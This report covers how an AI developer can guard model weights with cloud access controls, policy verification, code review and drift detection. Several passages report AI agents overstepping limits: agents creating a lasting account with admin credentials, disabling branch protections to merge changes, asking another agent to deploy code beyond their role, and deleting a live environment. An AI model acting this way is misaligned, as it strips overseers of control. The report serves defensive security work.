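AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of María, an administrator who lets Zhang create user accounts only if each account has a boundary that she wrote. The boundary blocks access to the company's logs. When Zhang forgets to attach it, his request to create the account fails. He can't edit the boundary or remove it from anyone, including himself.

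Zhang still has a lot of power. AWS notes that he can create a user with access to storage he can't reach himself, so María is in effect trusting him with that storage. He can also reset the password of any user except María. If the company had a second administrator whom María forgot to exclude as well, Zhang might be able to sign in as that person.

Boundaries have another gap. A resource can have its own list of who may use it, and in some cases being on that list gives a user access that their boundary doesn't allow. An explicit denial in the boundary blocks this access, so a developer that relies on boundaries should include an explicit denial for the weights.

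Even an explicit denial wouldn't stop Omar, because the backup program reads the weights with its own role. The developer would also have to stop him from changing the program's code by himself, for example by requiring a colleague to approve each change.

María can remove these protections, and so can anyone else allowed to edit the boundary, detach it or drop the condition on Zhang. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* recommends that a central team maintain the boundaries while developers create roles within them. That reduces the number of people who can lift a boundary, but it doesn't require them to get one another's agreement first.

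### Limits set above the account

A company can group its AWS accounts into an organisation and set limits on them at the organisation level. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these limits bind every user and role in a member account, including the root user, with a few exceptions. A local administrator can't override them by granting more permissions. The hypothetical developer could keep the weights in a separate account and use such a limit to stop that account's administrators from changing who can read the weights.

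The limits don't apply to the management account, which runs the organisation, so AWS advises customers to keep their resources in other accounts. The limits also don't restrict people outside the organisation, so a bucket's own policy could still give an outsider access. The developer would need to restrict who can edit that policy as well.

A member account that leaves the organisation is no longer subject to its limits. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends a rule that stops accounts from leaving without approval. Organisations created through the AWS website after 10 July 2026 get this rule automatically, but older ones have to add it themselves.

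Administrators of the management account can remove all of these limits. AWS once required them to manage the limits from that account, but now lets them delegate the work to others. Switching off this type of policy detaches every limit at once, and switching it back on doesn't restore them. If one person can do this alone, the developer still has an administrator who can weaken the rules, only at a higher level.

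Detectors must account for boundaries and organisation-wide limits, or they will report routes that don't work. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announced a commercial tool that the company says evaluates both together with ordinary permissions.

### Time-limited roles

A developer can make administrators request a powerful role and get approval each time they need it, then grant the role for a few hours instead of permanently. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager works this way. This makes a stolen login less useful, because most of the time it has no special permissions.

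However, an administrator could use those few hours to create an account or change a program that keeps its access after the role expires. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents similarly used administrator credentials to create a lasting account. One of AWS's schemes for temporary access partly addresses this problem. *Understanding permissions* explains that permission boundaries cap any roles a person creates or manages during a session, so those roles can outlast the session but can't exceed the cap.

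On Google Cloud, anyone who can edit the approval settings or the resource's allow policy can bypass this protection, but on AWS, approval teams must agree to changes to their own settings.

Temporary permissions also make audits harder, because an auditor may check when a program holds only harmless roles. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) gives the example of a program that can only read data today but has repeatedly gained and lost full ownership rights, and argues that auditors should rate it by the highest level of access in that cycle. The same kind of pattern recurred across 18 observation periods in one large organisation's records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. These records don't prove that a program could raise its own permissions again, because an administrator may have approved every increase.

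### Applying the results to an AI developer

None of these studies examined an AI developer's cloud, so their rates may not apply there. A frontier developer probably has a stronger security team than the average open-source project. But its researchers constantly write new programs and need broad access to run them, which creates more opportunities to gain access indirectly.

Detectors also cover only the operations programmed into them. TAC's templates describe AWS, not services a developer built for itself, such as OpenAI's AccessManager, and they wouldn't have included the password spreadsheet in the Rhyne case. Someone at the developer would have to add those connections to the graph by hand.

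The studies give a developer good reason to search its own system before claiming that no one person can reach the weights. The developer could set the weights as the target and treat each employee, program and AI agent in turn as untrusted. If the search found that Omar could reach the weights alone, the real approval threshold would be zero, even if the settings file set a higher one. Finding no route would be weaker evidence, because the detector might lack the template for a route that exists.

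An outside auditor could run a limited version of this search without seeing the whole system. Hu and Khurshid built a second detector for companies that don't want to reveal everything. The company chooses which entities to disclose, and it can answer or decline each question about their permissions. In the synthetic tests, this detector missed 57% of escalations with a limit of ten questions and 27% with a limit of 100. It found both real escalations within 60 questions.

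Those tests used simulated customers and hid entities at random. A developer with something to hide could instead withhold the roles that matter, so an auditor who found no route to extra access would have learned little. Any route the auditor did find would still need fixing, however little the developer had disclosed.

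## Checking rule changes by automated proof

A developer can test a proposed rule change with sample requests, but this can miss problems with requests nobody thought to try. Some tools instead translate the access rules into a logical formula and prove how an edit affects the decision on every possible request. They avoid the undecidability problem described earlier by examining fixed versions of the rules rather than every future series of changes.

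### From a policy to a formula

Each statement in a policy is a condition on the facts in a request, such as who is asking and which file they want to read. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, a 2018 paper on Amazon's checking tool Zelkova, combine the statements like this:

```
Allowed = (Allow1 or Allow2 or ...) and not (Deny1 or Deny2 or ...)
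```

In their example, one policy for a university course lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The second allows everything the first does, but it also lets students read the class roster and strangers read the answers, because the denial covers only students. Someone skimming the second policy might see the denial and assume the answers were safe.

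To find out whether an edit grants new access, the tool looks for a request that satisfies this formula:

```
New and not Old
```

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does this search. It is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. It tries combinations of true and false for the parts of the formula and checks whether any actual names, numbers or network addresses fit. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, a specific request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If it rules out every possibility, it has proved that the edit allows no new requests.

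Swapping "Old" and "New" finds requests that people would no longer be able to make. The two answers together give one of four verdicts:

| Does the edit add access? | Does it remove access? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A developer needs both answers, because an edit that only removes access can still cause a lockout like the one in San Francisco.

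### A tidy-up that exposes the weights

Suppose the hypothetical developer lets its evaluation team read two folders, and an engineer proposes replacing two lines with one:

```
Old:  evaluators may read  models/eval-reports/*
      evaluators may read  models/eval-logs/*

New:  evaluators may read  models/eval-*
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any sequence of characters. A reviewer who knew of only those two folders would think the change was a harmless simplification.

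The team and the action are the same in both versions, so the solver only has to find a file name that starts with "models/eval-" but isn't in either of the old folders. It might return "models/eval-x", which doesn't exist. To get a more useful answer, the engineer can add a condition that the file must be in an existing folder. If the company also keeps a copy of the weights for testing in a third folder, the solver returns a request like this:

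```
who:     evaluator
action:  read
file:    models/eval-weights/part-001
```

The engineer can now see the problem and restore the two original lines.

Patterns with several wildcards are harder. Any text that matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" also matches "a\*b\*b\*b", but Backes and colleagues found that two leading solvers couldn't determine this. Amazon therefore built an extra solver that converts each pattern into a simple machine that reads text one character at a time. Given enough time, this solver can always answer such questions.

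Some edits widen access while appearing to tighten it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (AWS, 2026) describes a shop whose AI agent may discount orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition looks stricter but narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount. AWS's analysis tool labels the new version "more permissive".

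### From Margrave to Access Analyzer

This way of comparing two versions of a policy goes back to Margrave, a tool for policies written in a standard language called XACML. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues built the tool and, in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), called the comparison change-impact analysis. They had in mind an administrator who rushes to stop a leak on a public web page and then wonders what else the fix changed.

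One test of Margrave, a tool for checking access policies, used a university's grading rules. A careless edit that added teaching assistants gave them the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight changes that granted new access, and four of them involved official grades, which assistants weren't supposed to assign. An administrator could have spotted the mistake from that list without first writing a rule about official grades. Margrave stored each policy as a diagram of yes-or-no questions leading to a decision, rather than using a solver. It took at most 355 milliseconds to load a policy and 10 milliseconds to check a property, though it handled only part of XACML, a standard language for writing access policies.

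Zelkova brought this kind of checking to a large commercial cloud. Wildcards make its questions PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases could take impractically long, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer, or returns "unknown" if time runs out or the policy contains something it can't handle.

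Amazon reported in 2022 that it was running a billion queries a day, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the same figure. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that a single solver, cvc5, now handles about that many calls a day across Amazon's products. These figures show that the method is fast and cheap enough for routine use, but not how many dangerous edits it has caught. Many of the queries come from scheduled scans of policies that nobody has changed.

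AWS customers can run similar checks with IAM Access Analyzer. Its "no new access" check compares an edited policy with a reference version and fails if the edit allows any access that the reference doesn't. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes another check, in which a company lists critical permissions that its developers shouldn't grant. In July 2024 AWS added a check for policies that grant public access. A company can run these checks before an edit takes effect and reject any policy that fails. The "no new access" check would have stopped the engineer's tidy-up.

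### Cedar and proofs about the checker

AWS designed a newer policy language, Cedar, to be easier to analyse. It leaves out features, such as general loops, that make exact analysis difficult (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). On three sample applications, Cedar's analysis tool took an average of about 75 milliseconds to translate and answer a question.

Cedar's analysis is sound, meaning that if it reports no violation, there isn't one. It is also complete, meaning that any violation it reports is possible under the rules. Zelkova is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that Cedar's translation has both properties. Torlak later proved them for five whole analyses in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The general framework took about 660 hours to build and prove, and adding the five analyses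 took one more working day.

Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. The tool solved a typical query in less than 40 milliseconds and found possible mistakes in three applications. These were redundant rules and rules that had no effect because others already covered the same requests. They can confuse whoever edits the policy next, but they are much less serious than a rule that exposes model weights.

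AWS released a free version of the comparison tool in 2025. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows the tool catching an edit that removes access by mistake. A photo-sharing company splits one long rule into three shorter ones, and the new ban on viewing private photos also applies to the photos' owners. After the company rewrites the ban as an exception, the tool reports that the old and new policies are equivalent.

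### The previous version or a fixed invariant

Comparing a new policy with the previous version takes little preparation, because the old policy serves as the standard. But the comparison flags every loosening, including legitimate ones, and misses faults that the old policy already had. Access can also widen gradually if people approve a series of small loosenings.

An invariant is a statement that must stay true after every change. The tool checks each new version against the same statement, so it doesn't matter when a fault arose. With Zelkova, an administrator can write the invariant as a second policy that sets the most access anyone may have, and the tool looks for a request that the real policy allows but the second policy doesn't. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that allows files to be read only from its own network.

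*How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that the company Stedi built to help show that its access rules satisfy a single demanding invariant, that accounts belonging to the company or its staff can never reach customer data. A frontier developer could do something similar for model weights, but its invariants would have to include conditions because some of its staff need access.

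### Three invariants for model weights

The hypothetical developer could start with these three. Each must hold for every possible request, and "⇒" means "only if".

| In plain words | In logic |
|---|---|
| Nobody can read restricted weights without three approvals | allowed ∧ action = read ∧ label = restricted ⇒ approvals ≥ 3 |
| Nobody can read restricted weights from outside the protected network | allowed ∧ action = read ∧ label = restricted ⇒ network = protected |
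| Nobody can change the rules for restricted weights without four approvals | allowed ∧ action ∈ rule changes ∧ affects restricted assets ⇒ approvals ≥ 4 |

"Rule changes" has to include edits to role membership, asset labels, the list of approvers, the approval thresholds and the invariants themselves.

If the administrator lowered the threshold from three approvals to one, the first invariant would fail, and the solver would return a request to read the weights with only one approval. Comparing the rules with the previous version would also catch that edit. But the comparison would miss the permission that lets one administrator make the edit, because that permission appears in both versions. Only the third invariant would reveal it, and the solver would return a request by the administrator to edit the approval file with no approvals.

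The nightly backup program would also violate the first invariant, so the developer would have to name it as an exception. The exception would at least record that the program can reach the weights, and anyone reading it might ask who can edit the program.

### What the formula leaves out

Checking these invariants wouldn't reveal Omar's indirect route to the weights through the backup program. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that finding such routes often requires analysing how resources in different services are connected. A developer would need a detector like TAC as well as a policy checker.

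Group membership and labels can also fall outside the formula. Cedar's analysis covers every possible arrangement of people and groups, so its proofs stay valid when staff move between teams. But adding someone to the approver group or relabelling the weights doesn't change the policy text, so comparing the old and new text doesn't detect either change. The first two invariants would also miss the relabelling, because they cover only assets labelled "restricted". The third covers both changes, but only if the company makes them through the same permission system.

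A missing label can also stop a rule from working. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a rule produces an error, Cedar ignores that rule. A rule against exporting files labelled "restricted" could therefore have no effect on a file with no label. Cedar's separate validator rejects most rules that could fail this way, but the developer has to run it.

The checker's model of the cloud may also be wrong. For example, one type of AWS condition counts as met when the relevant fact is missing from the request. A message queue that appears to accept messages from one approved source may therefore accept them from anyone. Zelkova accounts for this, but a company that wrote its own checker and overlooked it could "prove" that such a queue accepted messages only from the approved source.

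Even careful teams make mistakes of this kind. Proving Cedar's properties exposed several bugs, and random tests comparing the working software with the Lean model found nearly two dozen more. AWS still runs these tests daily because the production service is a separate program that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also assume that the solver is correct, and the developers of cvc5 and Z3, the two leading solvers, have fixed hundreds of bugs in them. For most companies, I think a mistake in the model of the cloud is a bigger risk than a solver error, because many more people use and test the solvers.

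Someone also has to choose the invariants, and even a simple one can involve a judgement. In *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) report that Zelkova can class a policy as public if it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy just under the limit passes. People may also fail to think of an invariant. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the engine behind Access Analyzer, which instead produces a short summary of who has access, so that a security engineer can look for anything surprising.

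### Who controls the checker

A check protects the weights only if nobody can skip it unnoticed. At the hypothetical developer, someone who controls the checker's settings could delete an invariant or turn a failure into a warning. They could also supply a permissive policy as the "old" version, so a dangerous edit would appear to add no new access.

The settings also determine what happens when the tool returns "unknown". If the company counts that as a pass, an attacker could get past the check with a rule so complicated that the solver runs out of time. Amazon's check for public storage treats a timeout as public access, which is safer but can lock out legitimate users whose policies haven't changed. An administrator then has a reason to ask for an exception.

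A check is harder to skip if it runs inside the system that applies the rules. When a customer attaches Cedar policies to the gateway that controls an AI agent's tools, AWS analyses the whole set and refuses the operation if it finds certain logical errors. A developer could check its own invariants at the same point and require four approvals to change those invariants. Anyone who can replace the software that runs the check would still have to be on the list of trusted people.

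### Policies written by AI

AI systems now write access policies, and several recent studies have measured how well. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested 372 written requirements. When asked directly, a language model produced a fully correct policy for fewer than one in six, mostly because it produced no usable policy, which causes delay. When it did produce one, it included all the necessary denials in only three of the eight policies that needed them, and a missing denial can leave access open. A system that broke the task into steps included them all in seven of eight.

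A policy can be valid and still allow the wrong things. In *Reparo* (2026), AI models wrote policies based on the contents of software projects and used a checker's error messages to fix mistakes. After repair, all 887 Cedar policies from a Claude model were valid, as were 854 of 862 from a DeepSeek model. But when GPT-5.4 independently wrote 1,213 test requests with the decision it expected for each, the Claude model's policies matched only 86.5% of those decisions. Some of the tests may have been wrong, so the remaining 13.5% isn't an error rate, but it is far too much disagreement for rules that protect model weights.

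Some of the errors language models make when writing access rules look like the engineer's tidy-up. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a model should give developers access to "project-data/\*" but writes "project-\*" instead. AWS's 2026 service uses a language model to draft Cedar policies from plain English, then uses automated proof to look for errors, such as rules that allow everything or nothing. AWS says this greatly improves accuracy but gives no figure. The "project-\*" rule would probably pass those general checks, since it allows some requests and denies others. To catch it, a checker would need to compare the new policy with the previous one or test an invariant about the other folders.

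In *AutoCedar* (2026), an AI agent writes a policy and a solver checks it against a list of things the policy must do. The agent also draws up that list from the written requirements. If it misunderstands a requirement, it could make the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed. A developer that lets AI draft its access rules should therefore have people write the invariants that the solver checks, and shouldn't let the AI system that drafts the rules edit those invariants.

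## How well people review changes to access rules

A solver can show that an edit loosens a rule, but under policy as code, one of the author's colleagues usually decides whether to accept the edit.

### What the reviewer sees

On a site such as GitHub, the review page shows the edited lines, a few unchanged lines around them and the author's explanation. It rarely shows who would gain access. Suppose the hypothetical developer receives this proposal, with the explanation "let build-tools help with failed backups":

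```
  backup-maintainers:
    - omar
+   - build-tools
```

The plus sign marks the only new line. A second file lists the 60 engineers and two AI agents in build-tools. A third lets backup-maintainers edit the backup program, and a fourth lets that program read the model weights. The proposal therefore gives 62 more people and agents an indirect route to the weights, but a reviewer would have to read all four files to find it.

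Some tools show reviewers the effect of a change as well as its text. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes one called ACtests, which runs a small copy of the real system and lists the requests that a change would newly allow or deny. It found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of 193 public configurations of popular web applications. The maintainers have confirmed 54 of these vulnerabilities, so at least some were real faults that people had missed.

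### Who must review, and who can change that

A team can name required reviewers in an ownership file. At the hypothetical developer it might look like this:

```
/access-rules/   @security-team
/CODEOWNERS      @security-team
```

The first line requires the security team's approval for any edit to the access rules, provided the branch settings enforce it. The second protects the ownership file, because otherwise someone could delete the first line with an ordinary colleague's approval and then edit the rules. The team's membership and the branch settings also need protection, because someone can change them without editing either line.

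Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes how easily this protection can fail. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. He or she ran many AI coding agents through a personal GitHub account that could also change the branch settings. On 25 September 2026, an agent switched off enforcement for administrators, and agents merged nine proposals before switching it back on. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one proposal and restored the number ten seconds later. The method was the same as the hypothetical administrator's edit from three approvals to one, although nobody was trying to steal anything.

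Enforcement stayed on from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main copy (excluding those by an automatic updating program) had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account, though an auditor would have seen two people agreeing to every change. Manji had personally decided some of the 71 and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

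Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, listing only people in the ownership file and letting only people change the branch settings. The startup hadn't yet tested these measures. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to submit approvals that count toward the required number, so a rule requiring one approval no longer guarantees that a person reviewed the change. This makes the ownership file more important.

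### How administrators fix "access denied"

Many rule changes begin with a complaint that someone can't open a file they need. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined such cases from online forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of them, the administrator's fix granted too much access and made the system less secure.

Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. The software often showed little more than "permission denied", so administrators tried one change after another until the error went away. Most checked the logs, but only 1.6% looked at the program's source code. People who ask for help in public may have harder problems or less experience than a frontier developer's staff, so the 38.1% figure may not apply to that staff.

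A reviewer could still face the same problem, because a fix that grants too much access resolves the complaint as well as a precise one does, and the person who complained has no reason to object. To address this, a tool called *Multiview* suggests several possible fixes, each granting as few permissions as it can, and shows how each would affect access across the whole system.

### Experiments with code reviewers

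Experiments on ordinary code suggest that reviewers miss many security faults because they aren't looking for them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an experiment in which several developers missed a well-known vulnerability that is easy to detect. When the researchers told other developers that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant share of them found it.

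A real reviewer doesn't know in advance that a fault exists, so it is more useful to test whether a general reminder helps. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the faults in the code.

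A developer could apply this with little effort by asking every reviewer of a rule change to state who would gain access. However, the participants received their instruction once, for a single experiment, and a reviewer who sees the same question 20 times a day may stop thinking about it.

Researchers know less about how often reviewers catch faults in infrastructure code, the text files that define a company's servers, networks and permissions. They have catalogued faults such as passwords written into the files and unrestricted network access, but mostly by examining finished files, which don't reveal how many faults reviewers caught beforehand.

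### More changes to review

AI agents have increased the number of proposed infrastructure changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 such proposals on GitHub. The monthly total rose from about 12,700 in January 2025 to 35,400 in May 2026. Agents made fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, and their typical proposal was three to four times as long as a person's.

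About 10% of people's proposals broadened someone's permissions. The estimate for agents working through a developer's account was 14%, but the difference could be due to chance. Within the same project, reviewers accepted these agents' permission-broadening changes at nearly the same rate as people's. Maintainers recorded a rejection for only about 5% of the human-written proposals that were never adopted, although the reason many of them were not adopted was unclear.

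Most changes that loosen a rule are legitimate, which makes the bad ones hard to find. Suppose the hypothetical developer receives 300 infrastructure changes each working day, and 30 of them broaden permissions. Over 250 working days, that makes 7,500 changes that broaden permissions. If one of them is malicious, a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would make one mistake that year.

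### Whether reviewers stop looking

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which suggests that the code waited longer in a queue and then got less attention.

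The agents' proposals hadn't become shorter, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so it's unlikely that reviewers had just become more lenient about everything. They may have learned which agent changes they could trust, but approval rates alone can't distinguish that from carelessness.

Evidence from one company is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that AI-written changes there received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), also found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. But the company in the first study dealt with the growing volume mostly by moving review to automated systems, and late in the study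 it began approving some changes automatically.

Reviews also become rarer as people hand over more of the work to AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of proposals that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for proposals that did, and it dropped below 30% for developers who ran fleets of agents. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for AI-assisted proposals and to 46% for the rest, so human-written changes were getting less attention too.

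Some of the lowest review rates depend on which projects researchers count. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written code changes proposed to popular open-source projects. They found that 61% had no review and that a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. But in projects that had both AI-written and human-written proposals, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the kind of project seems to matter more than who wrote the code.

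### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can examine every change, but it may not save people time. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per proposal and 10% more proposals, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

AI reviewers have also moved from advising people to making decisions. Anthropic's review tool, announced in March 2026 in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, left approval to people. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic had a product, Claude Ship, that could approve proposals under policies set by the customer's team. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for its coding agent, Codex. When Codex needs permission while working, such as to reach a blocked network address, a second agent can answer requests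 that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for the first agent's settings, but changing who may approve requests also changes the access rules.

An AI reviewer's value depends partly on how much it differs from the AI that wrote the change. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company gives several review agents narrow, separate tasks, and that the agents don't share biases and blind spots. Separate tasks probably help, but copies of one model may still make the same mistakes. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo describes having a second model check 51 changes that Claude had already passed. The second model reported a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's logs, and a second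 review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, so the result is only a reason to test properly whether a different model catches more.

### What Anthropic and Amazon have disclosed

Anthropic has said more than most developers about AI-written changes to its own systems. Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, according to Clinton. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval, while AI can approve changes to other parts. The company logs each AI approval with its reasons, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

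In one case, human review stopped a change that an agent had exceeded its role to request. The agent investigated faults and had no right to deploy code, but after a model upgrade it messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to account for the other agents it can reach.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has a separate repository, where a classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Changes to some files always need a human approver. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

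That is good evidence that the process catches ordinary bugs. It would be weaker evidence that the process catches mistakes in access rules, because a permission that is too broad doesn't break anything, so nobody has a reason to reverse it. A developer that used such a classifier for access rules would also have to control who could edit it, because moving a file from the group that needs two people's approval to the group that needs nobody's has the same effect as lowering an approval threshold.

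Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. In response, Dave Treadwell, who ran the company's e-commerce technology, told staff that new measures would include having more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026). An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the failures. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause, as Fortune later reported.

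An earlier case at Amazon's cloud business was closer to an infrastructure change. In December 2025 engineers let the company's Kiro agent change a system that customers used, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times account summarised by The Decoder. Amazon disputes that account and blames user error.

A senior engineer might well have stopped Kiro from deleting the system. But a rule for AI-assisted changes works only if reviewers can tell which changes are AI-assisted. In Barrak and colleagues' data, for every openly labelled proposal from an agent, 2.6 others were submitted through developers' accounts and could be identified only by traces in the edits. It would be simpler to require senior approval for every change to an access rule, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

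### When a colleague wants the change to pass

These studies mostly concern accidental faults, which the people who introduced them would usually be glad to have found. A colleague who wants to loosen a rule can give an innocent explanation, submit the change on a busy afternoon and pick a reviewer who rarely objects. Terry Childs had a sensible reason for turning off password recovery on one device, and two people agreed to it.

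Reviewers' trust in their colleagues may also help a malicious insider. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written proposals less than human-written ones. Their actual behavior may differ from what they reported, but a reviewer who is suspicious only of AI-written proposals would be less prepared for a malicious insider.

A rule change is in one respect easier to review than ordinary code, because a change from three approvals to one is visible in the text, while a programming fault may depend on how several functions interact. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often reviewers would notice a blatant loosening, but they probably overestimate how often reviewers would notice one like the build-tools proposal, where the harm depends on files not shown on the page. One of Manji's engineers said that review mattered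 when it tested a change "against something outside the diff", meaning outside the edited lines.

Reminders and better displays also wouldn't help with a reviewer who understands a bad change and approves it because the chief executive asked.

A developer could measure how well its own reviewers do by occasionally submitting harmful test changes to the rules, while blocking them from taking effect. Anthropic already does something similar with new AI reviewers, trying to get malicious changes past them before it trusts them. The test changes would need plausible explanations and familiar authors, because obviously strange proposals would make the reviewers look better than they are. The developer would also need many test changes to get a precise estimate. If reviewers caught all 20 in a first test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. They would have to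 catch about 60 in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

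## Differences between written rules and live permissions

Reviewers and solvers check the written rules, but access depends on the permissions set in the live systems. Engineers call any difference between the two drift. An administrator can cause drift deliberately by editing a live system, but drift also has innocent causes, which make a deliberate edit harder to spot.

### How drift arises

Many differences begin as quick fixes. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) found through interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass the configuration files when ending an outage, tuning performance or debugging. A click or a single command is faster than writing and deploying an edit, but the difference remains until someone copies the change back into the files.

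Two tools can also manage the same resource. At the hypothetical developer, one program might set the approver group's membership from the rule files while another updates it from staff records, so each would overwrite the other's changes.

A new role on a folder can also let more people read a bucket inside it, even if the bucket's own file hasn't changed. Cloud providers also write ready-made policies and can edit them later. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added the right to read stored files to a policy for its support service. AWS had meant to give the service access only to metadata.

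*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) notes that when new permissions are deployed, software bugs can leave them in force on only some of the intended services. If the change was meant to remove someone's access, that person may still have it on the other services.

Departing staff also leave permissions behind when an administrator removes their names from the written list but not from every system. According to vendor data in BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge*, deactivated users hold 16.5% of all permissions assigned to users in identity platforms. Deactivated users normally can't sign in, but their permissions could become usable again if someone reactivates their accounts.

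### A grant that nobody wrote down

Some permissions never appear in the files at all. Suppose the hypothetical developer compares its files with the live system:

| Setting | Written | Live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup role can read the weights | yes | yes | match |
| Approvals needed | 3 | 3 | match |
| Contractor can read the weights | not listed | yes | not checked |

A tool that starts from the written list checks only the permissions on that list, so it can report no drift even when other permissions are live. Terraform, a widely used tool for applying infrastructure files, has this limitation. HashiCorp, its maker, states in *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* that Terraform can't detect drift in resources it doesn't manage.

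*Improve cloud coverage reduce infrastructure drift*, Snyk's demonstration of a scanner it sells, shows what a comparison of written rules with live permissions can miss. The scanner found six resources, but Terraform managed only three of them. The other three were a new user, that user's access key and a grant of full administrator rights to someone else.

A scanner has to start from the live system to find unlisted grants. The cloud has no central list of its resources, so the scanner must query each service in each region. Yang and colleagues warn that constant scanning is slow and costly and can exceed the provider's request limits. A developer could reduce the work by scanning only for permissions that give access to the weights, but it would have to include inherited ones.

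Some tools don't check the live system. In an example from AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets*, a developer opens a remote login route for debugging and forgets to close it. The standard preview compares the new file with the last one deployed. Because the two files are identical, it shows no changes. In November 2025, AWS added a three-way comparison that includes the live settings and reveals the forgotten route (AWS, 2025).

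### Periodic scans and event streams

A periodic comparison can miss a change that someone reverses before the next scan. If the developer scans every six hours, a change that lasts one hour has a one in six chance of being live during a scan. The ten-second change to Manji's approval setting would have had a chance of about one in 2,200. An administrator who knows the schedule can make and reverse a change between scans.

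A detector can instead watch the stream of events that the cloud records whenever someone changes a setting. On AWS, the CloudTrail service supplies these events. The average delay is about five minutes, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, but AWS doesn't guarantee it.

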